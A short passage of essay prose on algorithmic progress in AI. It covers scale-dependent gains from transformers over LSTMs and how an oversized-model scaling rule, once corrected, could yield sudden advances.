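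There is also evidence that an algorithm's value can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. They attribute most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Researchers who could afford only small experiments would have seen little benefit from it, however varied their ideas were. Such improvements should become visible gradually, as laboratories buy more computing power.

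Advances can still arrive suddenly if every laboratory overlooks them for too long. Kaplan and colleagues' rule for choosing model size recommended models that were too large by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, and the excess grew by a factor of 1.7 with each tenfold increase in computing power. Correcting the rule therefore became more valuable the longer laboratories waited. The jump would be largest if laboratories shared such a mistake through several tenfold increases, and one laboratory would benefit most if it noticed the mistake first and kept the correction secret.
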